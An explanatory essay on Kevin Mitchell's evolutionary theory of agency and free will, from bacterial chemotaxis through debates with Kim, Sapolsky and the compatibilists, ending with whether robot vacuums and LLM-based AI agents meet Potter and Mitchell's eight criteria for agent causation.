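# Kevin Mitchell's evolutionary theory of agency and what it implies for AI

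## What does Mitchell mean by agency, and how does it begin in a single cell?

Kevin Mitchell is a neurogeneticist at Trinity College Dublin who studies how genes shape the wiring of the brain. His book *Free Agents: How Evolution Gave Us Free Will*, published in October 2023, traces the history of action from the first cells to human deliberation. Mitchell told the writer Melanie Challenger, in *Origins of Purpose*, that his earlier work on inborn differences between brains kept leading people to ask whether they really controlled what they did. That question led him to the more general one of how anything in the universe could act at all.

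Planets and electrons do not act; things happen to them or near them. Mitchell argues that organisms are different. In Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023), a podcast interview, he says that living things are "not just places where things happen" and that each, as a whole, is a cause in its own right. The biologist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* appeared that same autumn, argued instead that human choices reflect bodily states and neural processes outside anyone's control.

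### Agency and free will

Publishers Weekly's review of *Free Agents* (2023) quotes the book's definition of an agent as a living thing that can "act with causal power in the world" and do so for its own reasons. The definition makes two claims. The first, agent causation, is that an agent as a whole, and not only its parts or surroundings, causes what it does. The second is that the agent's reasons are its own, which is hardest to defend for a bacterium.

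Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, treat agent causation as necessary but not sufficient for free will. An agent acts for its own reasons, as a hungry animal does when it looks for food. A creature with free will can also reason about those reasons, and so has some influence over what it wants. For example, a person can notice their hunger, remember a promise to fast and decide to keep it. Mitchell (2023), in *Can evolution explain free will?*, reserves this ability to reason about reasons for humans, whose brains can model their own beliefs and desires and work on them deliberately. A bacterium could therefore be an agent without having any free will.

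Mitchell told Challenger that agency comes in degrees, and he does not look for a moment when it switched on. An early cell that merely kept itself going was not yet acting on the world. A cell that rearranges its chemistry when the food supply changes is acting "in a sense", and one that moves towards food is plainly acting. Mitchell prefers to keep the word "agency" for behaviour, though he admits that the choice is partly semantic. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) also count metabolism and plant growth as agency, and hold that there is no life without it. In this wider usage, "agent" comes close to meaning "alive", so calling something an agent explains little about it. Mitchell's narrower usage at least leaves room to ask which living things act, and how much.

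### The membrane and the work behind it

Potter and Mitchell set out eight criteria for agent causation. They use five to explain how agency begins in a single cell, and the other three (holistic integration, low-level indeterminacy and multiple realisability) to defend agent causation against people who would reduce the whole to its parts.

An agent has to be a distinct thing before it can do anything, so the list begins with *thermodynamic autonomy*, which means that the system has a physical boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Without a boundary, outside forces would pass straight through the system, and nobody could tell effects that began inside from those that began outside. A cell's boundary is its membrane. Much can change in the surrounding water without changing anything inside the cell, which is what Mitchell means by calling organisms causally insulated.

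A cell needs energy to stay insulated from its surroundings, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that ordered things fall apart unless something uses energy to keep them ordered. Cells pump protons across a membrane and let them flow back through a protein that uses the flow to make ATP, the molecule they use as fuel. Mitchell follows the biochemist Nick Lane in tracing this arrangement to vents on the sea floor, where natural proton gradients may have powered organic reactions in the pores of the rock before a fatty film enclosed them. Mitchell told Big Biology that this history is "extremely speculative and hand wavy". The amount of energy needed to stay alive is much better known. Rosslenbroich and colleagues give an estimate that the cells of a resting person turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP an hour, rising to 30 kilograms in hard exercise.

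The second criterion is *persistence*. A rock lasts because it is hard and inert, whereas a cell lasts through self-maintenance, the continual work by which its reactions recreate the conditions for one another. In the simplified example Mitchell gave Challenger, A makes B, B makes C, C makes D, and D makes A again. The atoms come and go but the pattern stays, and Potter and Mitchell take the persistence of the pattern to be the persistence of the organism. Self-maintenance cannot be enough for agency, because a whirlpool also keeps its shape while water runs through it, a comparison the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) uses for the unity of an organism in *Explanation in Biopsychology*. Potter and Mitchell would agree, since they require all eight criteria together.

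A membrane keeps some influences out, but those that get in might still determine everything the cell does. The third criterion is therefore *endogenous activity*, which starts inside the system and which outside signals adjust rather than simply trigger. Most of the evidence Potter and Mitchell offer comes from nervous systems. Almost all animals have circuits that generate rhythms without prompting and help to drive walking, swimming or flight. People in sensory-deprivation experiments report hallucinations. In brain imaging, task-specific activity is typically only 1–2% of background activity in the relevant areas, according to a 2010 review by the neurologist Marcus Raichle that Potter and Mitchell cite. The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as it does during a difficult task.

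That figure is hard to reconcile with a brain that idles until a stimulus arrives. It is weaker evidence for independence from the environment, because a 1% change in the right place can decide what an animal does next. It also isn't evidence about bacteria. The case for a single cell rests on a metabolism that runs with or without a stimulus, and on Mitchell's observation that bacteria are already active when new information arrives and fit it into what they are doing.

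### A bacterium swims towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by chemotaxis, which means moving up or down a chemical gradient. Receptor proteins span its membrane. When a food molecule binds to a receptor's outer end, the whole protein changes shape, and the change at the inner end starts a chain of reactions that reaches the flagellum, a long rotating filament. The flagellum drives the cell forward when it turns one way and makes it tumble and set off in a new direction when it turns the other way.

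The food molecule stays outside the cell. Potter and Mitchell write that only a signal crosses the membrane, not matter or energy. That is a little too strong, since a protein cannot change shape without some energy moving. But the energy for swimming comes from the cell's own supply, and the signal's effect depends on how the cell is set up to respond to it, which would not be true of a molecule that pushed the cell along. Potter and Mitchell call the signal's effect on the cell informational causation.

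A single reading of the food concentration would not tell the cell where to go, so it compares the current level with the level a little earlier in its swim. If the level is rising, the cell tends to keep going. (Mitchell told Challenger that the bacterium compares its front end with its back end, but the paper with Potter and the Big Biology interview both describe a comparison over time.) This matters to the theory because a comparison over time requires a memory, however short, so even here the response depends on the cell's own recent past.

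The same molecule does not always produce the same swimming response, either. The cell's metabolic state constantly modulates the pathway from receptor to flagellum. Acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances also affect the cell's behaviour, and Potter and Mitchell mention work on *E. coli* in which heat-shock signalling altered respiration, a quite different system. Experimenters who hold all these conditions constant correctly see a clean chain from stimulus to movement, but Mitchell objects that the constancy comes from the laboratory and that a bacterium in the wild receives many signals at once.

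Mitchell is willing to call what a bacterium does a basic kind of cognition, because it registers the state of the world and its own state and settles on what to do. But a heating controller with several sensors and a short memory would also fit that description, so something further has to make the outcome matter to the bacterium.

### How food becomes good

Suppose some early cells happen to have receptors wired to move them toward sugar, and others do not. The cells that move toward sugar eat more often, live longer and divide more, so later populations consist largely of their descendants. Mitchell regards this as nearly a truism, since whatever tends to persist will persist. After enough generations, the surviving cells approach sugar and move away from toxins. Potter and Mitchell say that sugar now *means* something good to the cell and the toxin something bad, because these responses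 helped its ancestors survive. They call this dependence of present responses on past success *historicity*.

Meaning in this sense is just information that has some value relative to a goal. The bacterium's goal is to get food, which serves its wider goal of staying in existence. The sugar has no goal, and Mitchell denies that the universe has one. "Nothing matters to a rock but things matter to a bacterium," he told Challenger. To the bacterium, the signal simply means "approach"; it doesn't first identify sugar and then decide to approach it. Mitchell thinks organisms evolved ways to respond to things long before they evolved ways to identify them, which required nervous systems.

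Potter and Mitchell hold that the sugar is good for the cell as a whole, not for a part such as a receptor protein, because selection keeps or removes entire cells. They call this *agent-level normativity*. By the same reasoning, the value in an animal lies in the whole body. Most body cells leave no descendants that outlive the body, but they share their genes with the germline cells that do, so natural selection favours whatever helps the body survive and reproduce. Mitchell describes cancer as cells returning to agendas of their own.

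Millikan's theory of biological function gives this some support. On her view, a part's function is what its ancestors repeatedly did to keep the cycle of birth, development and reproduction going, whatever the part can do now. So a malformed receptor still has the function of detecting food, even though it fails to do so. Function also doesn't depend on what usually happens, since little fish are typically eaten by bigger fish, but being eaten is not part of how they are meant to work. A theory based only on present dispositions would have trouble explaining what had gone wrong in either case.

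Millikan's cycle, however, includes reproduction, which can conflict with an organism's self-maintenance. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims upriver, spawns and dies. The journey is right by the standard of what worked for its ancestors, but it is ruinous for the salmon's own self-maintenance. Potter and Mitchell say that selection depends on both persistence and reproduction, yet they describe the purpose of the whole system as persisting. The two standards agree for a hungry bacterium, so Potter and Mitchell do not have to choose between them in that case.

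### Whose reason is it?

The bacterium's turn towards sugar has two kinds of cause, a distinction Potter and Mitchell take from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains it with a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever made the fall in temperature switch on the heater rather than the washing machine, in this case the person who did the wiring. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For *E. coli*, the trigger is sugar at the receptor, and the structuring cause is the long history of selection that coupled the receptor to the flagellum.

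If all of that is true, selection explains why the response exists. But does that mean the bacterium responds for a reason of its own?

Dretske would have denied that a signal's meaning explains what *E. coli* does. As Ganson recounts in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, he thought that the information in a signal explains behaviour only where the individual has learned from it. Some poison frogs are so lethal that no predator gets a chance to learn, so selection has to build the avoidance in. If the predators were isolated with harmless mimics, the bright colours would no longer carry any information about poison, but the predators would go on avoiding them exactly as before. An insect-eater that learned from painful meals to avoid striped prey, by contrast, will usually lose the habit once the stripes stop predicting anything. Dretske concluded that when avoidance is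 built in, the colour alone causes it and the colour's meaning has no effect. The behaviour of *E. coli* is also built in, so by the same argument it will climb a gradient of a useless molecule that fits its receptor.

Ganson replies that information explains why the response succeeds. If a larger share of the frogs really were poisonous, more of the predators' avoidances would be correct, even though nothing inside the predators had changed. That seems right, and it justifies much of the ordinary talk about information in biology, but Potter and Mitchell claim more. They say that meaning *drives* the behaviour, and explaining why a swim succeeds doesn't explain what drove it, because success depends on what the cell finds at the end.

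Potter and Mitchell could reply that meaning had its effect in the past, while selection was shaping the cell. Ludwig found a problem of order in Dretske's version of this argument, which concerned learned beliefs, and the same problem applies here. The receptor acquired its role because sugar at the receptor used to go together with food, and that past correlation explains the wiring. The signal has its meaning *as a result of* being wired in for that reason, so the meaning can't explain the wiring. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) makes a different objection, that selection explains how populations change, but what makes an individual system capable of being right or wrong about the world must be explained by how that system works now. Potter and Mitchell have a partial answer to Rama, because they want to include both mechanism and history and hold that the history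 is physically present in the cell's structure, but that structure would then produce the same swim whatever its origin.

Ludwig imagines becoming convinced that a certain person had existed for exactly five minutes. Anyone would still explain what that person did by citing reasons. Similarly, suppose chance assembled a cell that matched a living *E. coli* molecule for molecule. It would swim towards sugar, and without food it would starve. If ancestry alone determines what is good for a cell, sugar isn't good for this one, because it has no ancestors. Potter and Mitchell give this answer some support by calling each of their criteria necessary, though they also treat each as a matter of degree. If self-maintenance is the standard, sugar is obviously good for the cell. Mitchell has said things that fit both answers. He told Challenger that natural selection puts the purpose into the organism,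 but in his 2023 article purpose arises with self-sustaining organisation and selection comes in afterwards. The article's account handles the chance-made cell better, but it makes history much less important than the paper with Potter suggests.

Another, simpler objection is that a bacterium has no reasons because it is not aware of any. Mitchell agrees in *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will* that it is not aware of them, and that its policies are built into its biochemistry. Potter and Mitchell answer that reasons need not be conscious and mostly are not, and that being driven by meaning is the same thing as having reasons. They have a good case on awareness, since people often act for reasons they could not report. Their case is weaker on whether the reasons belong to the bacterium. A thermostat also switches on the heater for a reason, but that reason belongs to whoever installed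 it. Mitchell can say that nobody installed the bacterium, and that the bacterium itself is harmed if its wiring is wrong. This shows that it has a stake in the outcome. But a person's pupils also narrow in bright light to that person's benefit, because of a similar evolutionary history, and few would call this something the person does for a reason. Mitchell's best reply is that the pupil reflex involves only one part of the person, whereas the bacterium's swimming depends on the state of the entire cell. If so, the claim that the reason is the bacterium's own depends on the claim that the whole bacterium is the cause.

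## Can an animal, and not just its neurons, cause what it does?

Unlike a bacterium, an animal has a brain, so its behaviour could be attributed to the brain rather than to the animal as a whole. Mitchell therefore has to explain how nervous systems came to control behaviour, and then show that the animal itself is in control, and is not merely the place where the control happens.

### From nerve nets to deliberation

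The first nervous systems probably resembled the nerve nets of jellyfish and of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative. Potter and Mitchell suggest that these early systems evolved alongside muscles and coordinated the movements of a many-celled body. Links to sensory cells then let the animal choose movements that suited its surroundings. At this stage, a signal's meaning to the animal is hardly separable from the movement it produces.

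Larger nervous systems also have interneurons, which sit between the neurons for sensing and those for moving. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell*, Mitchell explains that an interneuron can compare touches at opposite ends of the animal, or the present with the recent past. Further layers allow more abstraction. In vision, early neurons combine the output of several light-sensitive cells, while later ones respond to edges, then to objects, then to kinds of object. Each layer discards detail, because the animal needs to know what the light bounced off, not which photons arrived. The result is an internal representation, a pattern of activity that stands for something in the world and that the animal can use without acting on it immediately.

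Once perception no longer triggers action directly, an animal can try out an action mentally before taking it. In Mitchell's account, possible actions come to mind, mostly out of habit, and an evaluative system predicts how each would turn out. If the usual options keep failing, a small region of the brainstem called the locus coeruleus sends norepinephrine to the cortex, which loosens the habitual patterns and allows stranger ideas to come up. Most of these are bad, so the animal still needs to evaluate them before acting.

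Short-term goals are often part of longer-term ones. Mitchell's example was his interviewer taking a drink from a mug. The interviewer had decided to drink, and his motor cortex controlled the path of his arm. He had brought the mug because he expected to need it during the interview, and Mitchell stayed in the room because of the plan to do the interview. Neurons closer to the front of the brain carry information about plans that cover longer periods. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which can do little besides move forwards or backwards, mostly reacts to what is touching it now.

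On the Brain Inspired podcast, Mitchell also described a way to measure autonomy that comes from the work of David Krakauer and Jessica Flack. It measures how much an organism's present state reveals about its later state, and the further ahead that information extends, the more autonomy the organism has. By itself, this measure would give a rock a high score because a rock changes so little, so it is more useful for comparing systems that already meet the other criteria.

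Mitchell thinks free will requires reasoning about reasons, which is this same machinery applied to a person's own thoughts, as when someone asks how certain they are of a belief or where it came from. He also calls it "conscious cognitive control". Babies barely have it, and it varies between adults. He does not claim to know why any of it should feel like something.

### Three threats and Kim's question

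Even if all of this is true, the animal itself might not cause what it does. With optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light, experimenters can make a mouse freeze or seek food. Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, cite a study which found that one group of cells in the hypothalamus "drives" appetitive behaviour in mice. If switching on those cells is enough to produce the behaviour, it is unclear what the mouse as a whole adds to the explanation.

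In their earlier paper, Potter and Mitchell divide the opposition to agent causation into three threats. *Vertical reductionism* holds that the smallest physical parts determine everything the whole does. *Horizontal reductionism* holds that some component inside the animal, such as a circuit or a particular desire, causes what the animal does. *External determinism* holds that the environment determines what the animal does. They answer external determinism by pointing out that even a bacterium is insulated from its environment and generates activity from within. They add that the senses rarely supply enough information to settle what an animal should do, so it has to look for more.

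The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave vertical reductionism its best-known form. If a person's thirst arises from a physical state of the brain, and that state is enough to make the hand reach for a glass, then the thirst itself seems to add nothing. The same problem arises for the whole animal, and for anything else above the level of basic physics.

### Is one part in charge?

Potter and Mitchell reject the idea that some component is in charge. They appeal to *holistic integration*, a mutual dependence among parts so strong that nobody can explain one part's behaviour in isolation. Neurons in the visual cortex, for example, change their activity when an animal runs, flexes a hind limb or moves its face slightly. Decisions involve many brain regions that keep adjusting one another until they settle into a new state together. On this view, the optogenetic experiments and tightly controlled experiments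 on bacteria are both misleading because they hold the context constant.

The evidence shows that context matters everywhere in the brain, but not that explanations by parts fail. Aliya Rumana, a philosopher who debates Mitchell in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, describes research on how people stop a movement they have already started. Brain imaging pointed to a region in the right frontal lobe. Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack then proposed, in 2004, that this region sends its stop signal along a shorter route than the original command takes, so the signal can overtake the command. Rumana calls this a partial explanation, but it is a good one, and researchers reached it by finding a part and tracing its connections. Integration comes in degrees, and in some tasks one part plainly makes the decisive difference.

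Some philosophers say instead that a psychological state, such as a desire, causes the action, and that the animal is just where that state occurs. Potter and Mitchell reply that only an agent can have a desire, and that when all its beliefs, desires and intentions work together, that "just is agent causation". Their opponents could accept nearly all of this and still say that the states cause the action. The reply keeps agent causation free of mystery but makes it hard to tell apart from the view it was meant to replace.

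### Does physics leave a gap?

Even a perfectly integrated animal consists of particles, so Potter and Mitchell add *low-level indeterminacy*, which means that a system's exact physical state does not fix its next state. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the different things a system might do, and when an interaction occurs, one of them happens, apparently at random.

Many philosophers grant this but reply that the randomness averages out long before it reaches a neuron. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, agree that a single stray ion is unlikely to change a decision. But they argue that physical quantities never have infinitely precise values, so the present state of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until they dominate, does not fix its distant future. They cite simulations of three black holes whose paths depended on differences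 smaller than the Planck length, too small for physicists to give them a clear meaning. They argue that brains are chaotic too, and that a large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10<sup>14</sup> collisions a second.

This is a serious case against treating determinism as established, but it doesn't prove determinism false. Some deterministic interpretations of quantum theory make the same predictions as indeterministic ones, and in his 2023 article Mitchell himself says only that an open future is "at least" a "viable interpretation".

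Potter and Mitchell want indeterminacy because it provides "causal slack", which lets an animal's organisation influence what happens by constraining its parts. But even if Mitchell is right about the physics, Kim's defender can give up determinism and keep the argument. The exact physical state would then fix only the odds of each possible next state. Membranes and synapses are physical arrangements, so the exact state already includes them and the odds already reflect them. If the animal's organisation shifted the odds any further, it would break the laws of physics, and Potter and colleagues say it doesn't break them. So even if the particles don't settle everything in advance, the animal has no further influence on the odds.

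### Five spikes or more

The better reply to Kim is *multiple realisability*, which means that many different physical arrangements can carry the same higher-level pattern. A neuron receives brief electrical pulses, called spikes, from other neurons. If enough arrive close together, it fires a spike of its own. Otherwise, their effect fades.

As an invented example, suppose a neuron fires whenever five or more spikes reach it within ten milliseconds, with at most one spike in each millisecond. Of the 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible patterns of arrival, 638 contain at least five spikes and make the neuron fire, and the other 386 leave it silent. If spikes arrive in milliseconds 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, the neuron fires. If the last spike had come in millisecond 10 instead, the exact pattern would have been different, but the neuron would still have fired. If the last spike hadn't come at all,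 the neuron would have stayed silent. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, the neuron fired because at least five spikes arrived, not because they arrived in that exact pattern.

Suppose also that five or more spikes normally arrive when food is near, and that the neuron's firing helps start the animal moving toward it. All 638 patterns then mean "food" to the animal, and its approach depends on that shared meaning, not on the exact timing of the spikes. Potter and Mitchell think much of the brain works like this. Real neurons have more complicated requirements for firing, though, and some, such as those used in hearing, depend on exact timing.

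The step from a count to a meaning needs more support. In The Transmitter, Mitchell says that a pattern's meaning "just is the causal effects it has" in the system. If so, it is trivially true that patterns have their effects because of what they mean. The historical account of meaning that he gives for bacteria avoids this problem, but then the present wiring, rather than the history, seems to cause the behaviour. Reversal learning is a more helpful case. An animal learns that a tone signals a reward and approaches, then learns that the same tone now signals punishment and stays away. We can predict this change in behaviour from what the tone has come to mean, but not from the sound alone. A reductionist will correctly reply that some synapses also changed in between.

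Kim's defender can accept the whole example. On this occasion, five particular spikes arrived, opened particular channels and made the neuron fire. Those spikes were a complete physical cause, and the other 637 patterns had no part because they never happened.

The two sides are using different ideas of causation. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's movement produces the break by transferring energy. The weakness of the glass transfers no energy, but the window would not have broken without it. Potter and Mitchell call the ball's movement a production cause and the weakness of the glass a dependence cause. They argue that neuroscientists focus too much on production causes. A neuron's settings, which determine what inputs will make it fire, are dependence causes, and unlike the weakness of the glass, they keep changing with what the animal has learned and is attending to. Rumana resists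 calling such settings causes at all, because they explain what a neuron *could* do and something else has to explain what it did.

Philosophers who accept the dependence idea can still disagree about whether experiments show that mental states cause changes in the brain. In *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016) compare James Woodward and Michael Baumgartner, who both understand causes through what happens when something intervenes on them. On Woodward's account, experiments can show mental states causing changes in the brain as well as the reverse. On Baumgartner's, only brain stimulation experiments support a causal conclusion, which is that the brain affects the mind.

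A description of the exact spikes leaves out which changes would have altered the outcome, but a description of the animal as hungry and having noticed food includes this information. Mitchell's argument therefore gives a good reason to say that the animal caused its approach to the food. It does not show that the animal has a power beyond those of its organised parts. In *Mind Causality*, Rolls (2021) offers a more modest position that fits the evidence about as well. He holds that mental and neural descriptions cover the same events, and that causes operate within each level but never between them. Mitchell knows that the issue is not closed. After finishing the book, he told Brain Inspired that the question of choice "still just niggles at me", because it is hard to escape the thought that the physical machinery is simply working.

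### Sapolsky and the history nobody chose

Robert Sapolsky's case against free will rests on the chain of causes behind each behaviour, not on particles. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Rome, 2025) quotes him as saying that a brain generates a behaviour "because of the determinism that came just before", which had its own earlier causes, and so on. For every choice, these causes include genes, conditions in the womb and a childhood that the person did not select.

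Benjamin Libet's famous 1983 experiment matters less to this dispute than its reputation suggests, since both Mitchell and Sapolsky conclude little from it. Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up roughly 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Mitchell objects that the researchers averaged their recordings backwards from each movement, so they saw only the build-ups that ended in movement. He also cites an experiment by Liad Mudrik and Uri Maoz in which people used one hand or the other to direct real money to a charity. The build-up did not appear when people cared about the choice.

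In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) replies that the evidence for all these background causes is statistical. They influence what people do, but nobody has shown that together they leave only one possible action. He compares Sapolsky's picture to a "Justice Algorithm" that would take in a country's laws and precedents and print out the right sentence for any crime. Real cases are too varied for anyone to fix the weight of every consideration in advance, so judges have to weigh the considerations in each case. In the same way, a person in a new situation has to work out what matters most, with limited time and information.

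The point about influence is correct, but the point about judgment proves less than Mitchell thinks, because a process can handle situations that nobody foresaw and still be deterministic. A chess program constantly meets new positions, yet it returns the same move whenever its settings and starting state are the same. Mitchell adds that decisions could be deterministic only if the neural and physical processes beneath them were. But his own theory suggests that noise at one level can disappear at the next, since the five-spike neuron gives the same response across hundreds of different inputs. The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* argues that the levels can also differ the other way, so that an agent's choices could be open even if physics were deterministic.

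Mitchell also accuses Sapolsky of circular reasoning for arguing that people have no control now because they never had any before. Mitchell says people do learn self-control and can decide what sort of motives to cultivate, so their character is partly their own work. But he also said on Brain Inspired that he had hardly any control as a baby, and Sapolsky's argument can start there without being circular. A person's first attempt to improve their character must draw on abilities and wishes they didn't choose, and each later attempt draws on the results of earlier ones.

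How much this matters depends on whether the argument is about agency or blame. Sapolsky says that people have "no shred of agency", yet on Mitchell's reading he accepts that their beliefs and desires inform what they do, which is most of what Mitchell means by agency. Mitchell therefore has much the stronger case on agency. Sapolsky's main concern, however, is whether anyone ultimately deserves blame. Mitchell considers it incoherent to demand a self free of all prior causes, because such a thing would be a "random behavior generator" and not a self. Mitchell may well be right, but Sapolsky could agree and still conclude that nobody ultimately deserves blame.

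### Could a determined animal be an agent?

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Mitchell takes Daniel Dennett as their best representative. On Dennett's view, free will isn't threatened if an exact replay would always end the same way, as long as the person acts because they want to and would have acted differently had the situation been different. They would do the same thing in each replay because they wanted to.

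Mitchell calls this "a defensible position" but disagrees with it. He asks why a deterministic universe would contain agents. Animals devote a great deal of energy to machinery for choosing between actions, which seems pointless if they could only ever take one action. A compatibilist has a good answer. The machinery is useful whether or not the laws of physics are deterministic, because different situations call for different actions and an animal without it would do worse. Evolution needs variation among organisms, but selection works the same whether or not that variation is truly random. Programmers can evolve competent simulated creatures using number generators that produce the same sequence every time they start from the same point.

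Potter and Mitchell list low-level indeterminacy as a necessary condition for agent causation, but their best argument against Kim works without it. The 638 patterns would still all have the same effect in a deterministic world. The measure of autonomy Mitchell takes from Krakauer and Flack also doesn't depend on indeterminacy, since it rises as an organism's present state gives more information about its future. The philosopher Christopher Evan Franklin argues that the real reasons for believing in agent causation come from wanting to avoid a reductive view of agency, and have nothing to do with determinism or indeterminism.

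Potter and colleagues fairly complain in return that, if determinism is false, compatibilists have long defended free will against something that doesn't exist, and ought to ask whether their accounts can cope with indeterminism. McKenna (2025) argues that indeterminism is a difficulty for compatibilists too, and that their usual appeal to an agent's responsiveness to reasons doesn't remove it.

### What chance can add

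The difficulty is that an action might be a matter of luck. As Moore describes the problem in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, if nothing about the agent determines whether an action occurs, the agent seems to have no control over whether it does.

Mitchell told Brain Inspired that in an indeterministic world "the freedom comes for free", because many things could happen anyway. He thinks we need to explain control, which an organism exerts by preventing most of those things and making happen what it wants. On this view, randomness is mostly a nuisance that the animal restrains, but it is occasionally useful. Prey that always dodged left would soon be caught, and a person who doesn't care which sandwich to have can let noise in the brain break the tie. Randomness can also produce new ideas, which the person still evaluates before acting. Potter (2025),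 in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, extends this account to deliberation, with a model in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control to choose between them.

This explains how an agent can tolerate chance, but *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on Potter and Mitchell, raises a remaining problem. If control consists in restraining the indeterminacy, it is hard to see how the indeterminacy makes a choice any more the agent's own. Suppose a woman is torn between jobs in Dublin and London, and takes the one in Dublin. In an exact replay, with the same reasons and the same deliberation, she takes the one in London. Either choice would be hers, because she had her own reasons for it and nobody forced her. But nothing about her explains why she chose one job and not the other, since everything about her was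 the same up to that point. An open future gives her more than one possible action, but her control over which one she takes has to come from something else.

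## What would a machine need to be an agent?

Mitchell developed his account of agency by studying living things, but Potter and Mitchell say that they used organisms as examples and did not mean to rule out other systems. Because their eight criteria are matters of degree, they expect systems to have different "agency profiles", strong on some criteria and weak on others.

A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a useful test case because it seems to look after itself. AI agents are a harder case. These are built on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The industry calls such a model an "AI agent" when it uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a task over many steps, but a system can have that name whether or not it has agency in Mitchell's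 sense.

### Eight criteria, three systems

The verdicts on the bacterium below follow Potter and Mitchell, except where marked. The verdicts on the two machines are inferences from their definitions.

| Criterion | Bacterium | Robot vacuum (inferred) | AI agent in 2026 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | Yes: it works constantly to stay distinct from its surroundings | Slight: it has a casing and a battery, but the casing lasts without any work | Unclear: it runs on servers that other programs may share |
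| Persistence | Active: it keeps rebuilding itself | Passive: it lasts as a rock does, and people repair it | Passive: people store its files and maintain the hardware |
| Endogenous activity | Yes: its metabolism runs with or without a stimulus | A little: an internal timer can start a run | Some: it can take many steps after one instruction |
| Holistic integration | High | Low: an owner can replace a wheel and leave the rest alone | Mixed: the network is tightly integrated, but its tools and memory files are separable |
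| Low-level indeterminacy | Yes, as in all matter | Yes, but its circuits suppress the effects | Yes, but its circuits suppress the effects |
| Multiple realisability | Yes (inferred) | Yes | Yes |
| Historicity | Natural selection and a brief memory | Its design history and a saved map of the rooms | Training and saved notes |
| Agent-level normativity | Yes: food is good for the whole cell | No: a flat battery does it little harm | None evident: failure matters to the user |

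Multiple realisability does not distinguish organisms from machines. A digital chip treats any voltage within one range as a 1 and any voltage within another as a 0, so small physical differences don't affect what it does next. The same was true of the imaginary neuron that fired whenever five or more spikes arrived. If this is a good reason to say that the animal approached because it noticed food, it is an equally good reason to say that the vacuum returned to its charger because its battery reading was low.

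Low-level indeterminacy doesn't separate them either, since quantum theory applies to chips as well as cells. Engineers design circuits so that physical noise rarely changes a digit, and Mitchell could say this removes the slack an agent needs. But an engineer could easily connect the vacuum to a quantum random number generator, and that wouldn't seem to bring it any closer to acting for its own reasons.

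The language model also does fairly well on integration. In *Transforming Agency*, a study of whether language models are agents, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain that developers start with random settings, then compare the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word and adjust settings throughout the network to reduce the error. They repeat the comparison and adjustment an enormous number of times. Engineers do not assign any part of the network a role in advance, which makes it rather like the brain that Potter and Mitchell describe.

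Training also gives the model a history. Its internal patterns do what they do because similar patterns improved its predictions in the past. Whether this is the historicity Potter and Mitchell require depends on which passage one reads. In one, they describe an "evolution-like selection process that rewards persistence", which would exclude a process that rewards good predictions. In their summary, they refer to "given selection criteria" and mention persistence and reproduction only as the criteria in natural selection. A trained model qualifies under this looser wording, although its training never selected for its own survival.

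The main differences therefore lie in self-maintenance, endogenous activity, the kind of history a system has, and whether anything is good or bad for the system as a whole. The vacuum's return to its charger resembles a bacterium's swim towards food, but failure has different consequences. A starving bacterium eventually loses the structure that would let it use food, whereas the vacuum can sit for a month with a flat battery and work as before once somebody charges it. Failure affects an AI agent even less, because a failed task normally leaves the model unchanged.

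Potter and Mitchell set no minimum score for any criterion, so their framework can show that an AI agent differs greatly from a bacterium, but not exactly where agency stops.

### Building an entity first

In the epilogue to *Free Agents*, Mitchell suggests how engineers might close some of this gap. In a passage quoted in *Natural and artificial intelligence* (Alfonseca, 2026), he doubts that anyone can assemble "a bunch of algorithms" and have an entity appear. Engineers may instead need to start with something that has "the architecture of an entity" and let the algorithms develop within it. Mitchell offers this as a route to general intelligence. He wants the system, which could be a physical robot or a software entity in a simulated environment, to learn by acting on the world and seeing what changes.

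Developers of AI agents have mostly worked in the opposite order, first training a model on human writing and then adding features meant to make it an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros list five such additions: longer memory, planning, checking its own output, tools, and interaction with other agents. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep pursuing his goal. In *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Robert Yang, whose team combined language models with separate modules for cognitive control. Yang's agents live in a simulated environment, but their language models learned from human text before acting there.

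Mitchell's willingness to accept software entities doesn't fit easily with the paper he wrote with Potter. Suppose a program in a simulated world has to collect "energy" to keep running, and the computer deletes it when its energy reaches zero. The program's continued existence would then really depend on what it did. Potter and Mitchell can't dismiss the program just because it is a pattern, since they say organisms are patterns too. But they require an agent to have a physical boundary and to do physical work to maintain it, and here the power station and the computer's owner do that work. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts would meet the criteria much more convincingly.

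Mitchell ends the epilogue with a different kind of question: "The next question will be whether we should."

### Consciousness is a separate question

A machine could meet all eight criteria without feeling anything, because Mitchell considers bacteria agents but does not think they are aware of their reasons. His views on machine agency and machine consciousness are therefore separate.

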